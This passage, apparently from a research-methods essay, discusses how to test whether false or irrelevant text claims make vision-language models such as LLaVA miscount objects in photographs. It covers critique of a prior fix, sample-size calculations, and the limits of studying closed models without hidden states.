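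Researchers should then check whether the suggested fix works better than the others. Zhang tried something similar by sorting errors into three classes and giving two of them different treatments. One treatment added a middle layer's word scores to the model's final scores. In LLaVA-1.5, it changed 85.9% of answers in the class "encoded but disconnected" and none in the class "prior override". This gives the classes little support, because their definitions nearly guarantee the result. The "encoded but disconnected" errors were wrong "no" answers and the "prior override" errors were wrong "yes" answers. The middle layers leaned towards "yes" in both classes, so adding their signal could correct only the wrong "no" answers.

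Zhang also had to know the right answers to sort the errors. A fairer test would be to choose the fix using half of the photographs and apply it to the other half, including true claims to check for overcorrection.

### How many photographs

The number of photographs depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. Suppose that 20% of correct answers flip after an irrelevant claim and 30% after a false one. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false positive and want an 80% chance (the power) of detecting a real difference. These choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 on the bell curve. For two independent groups, the number needed in each is

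n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 − 0.2)² = 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01 ≈ 290

Only photographs that the model counts correctly under neutral wording contribute to the flip rate. If accuracy is 80% and each photograph serves in both groups, the study would need 290/0.8, or about 363 photographs. The proposed 400 would leave a margin of about 37.

Using the same photographs in both conditions usually reduces the number needed, because the groups are not independent. The McNemar test, which Abhinandan and colleagues used to compare prompt orders, uses only items whose outcome differs between the conditions. Suppose that 15% of photographs flip only after the false claim, 5% flip only after the irrelevant claim, and 15% flip after both. The totals are still 30% and 20%, but about 155 correctly counted photographs are enough. If flips in the two conditions are independent of each other,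 the number returns to about 290, so it is safer to plan for 290.

A test on a small subset can miss a real effect. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* found the same direction of effect in all five models it tested, but the McNemar test was not significant for LLaVA-NeXT (p = 0.227), which had only 21 usable items. Testing whether a false claim harms answers about blurred photographs more than answers about clear ones would take roughly twice as many photographs as detecting an equally large effect in either set. Searching many layers and positions also produces chance findings, so researchers should pick the layers using one half of the photographs and report results from the other.

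### What closed models would not allow

With a closed model, outsiders could still vary the claims and the blur, calculate flip rates, d′ and c, and run the matching test. They could find out whether the model copies irrelevant numbers and whether a uniform distortion could explain its errors. Watanabe's experiment on two Claude models shows that such tests are practical on a large scale. But Watanabe received only one-word answers and summaries of the models' thinking, which are also reports.

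Without hidden states, researchers cannot compare visual tokens, train probes, use the logit lens or patch activations. They can send the text before the picture, but they cannot tell whether any extra harm comes from altered visual tokens or from the distance between the question and the answer. They also cannot tell whether the error arises in the fusion layers or in the output decision. The developer of a closed model would have to run the internal tests or give outside researchers access to the hidden states to settle this.
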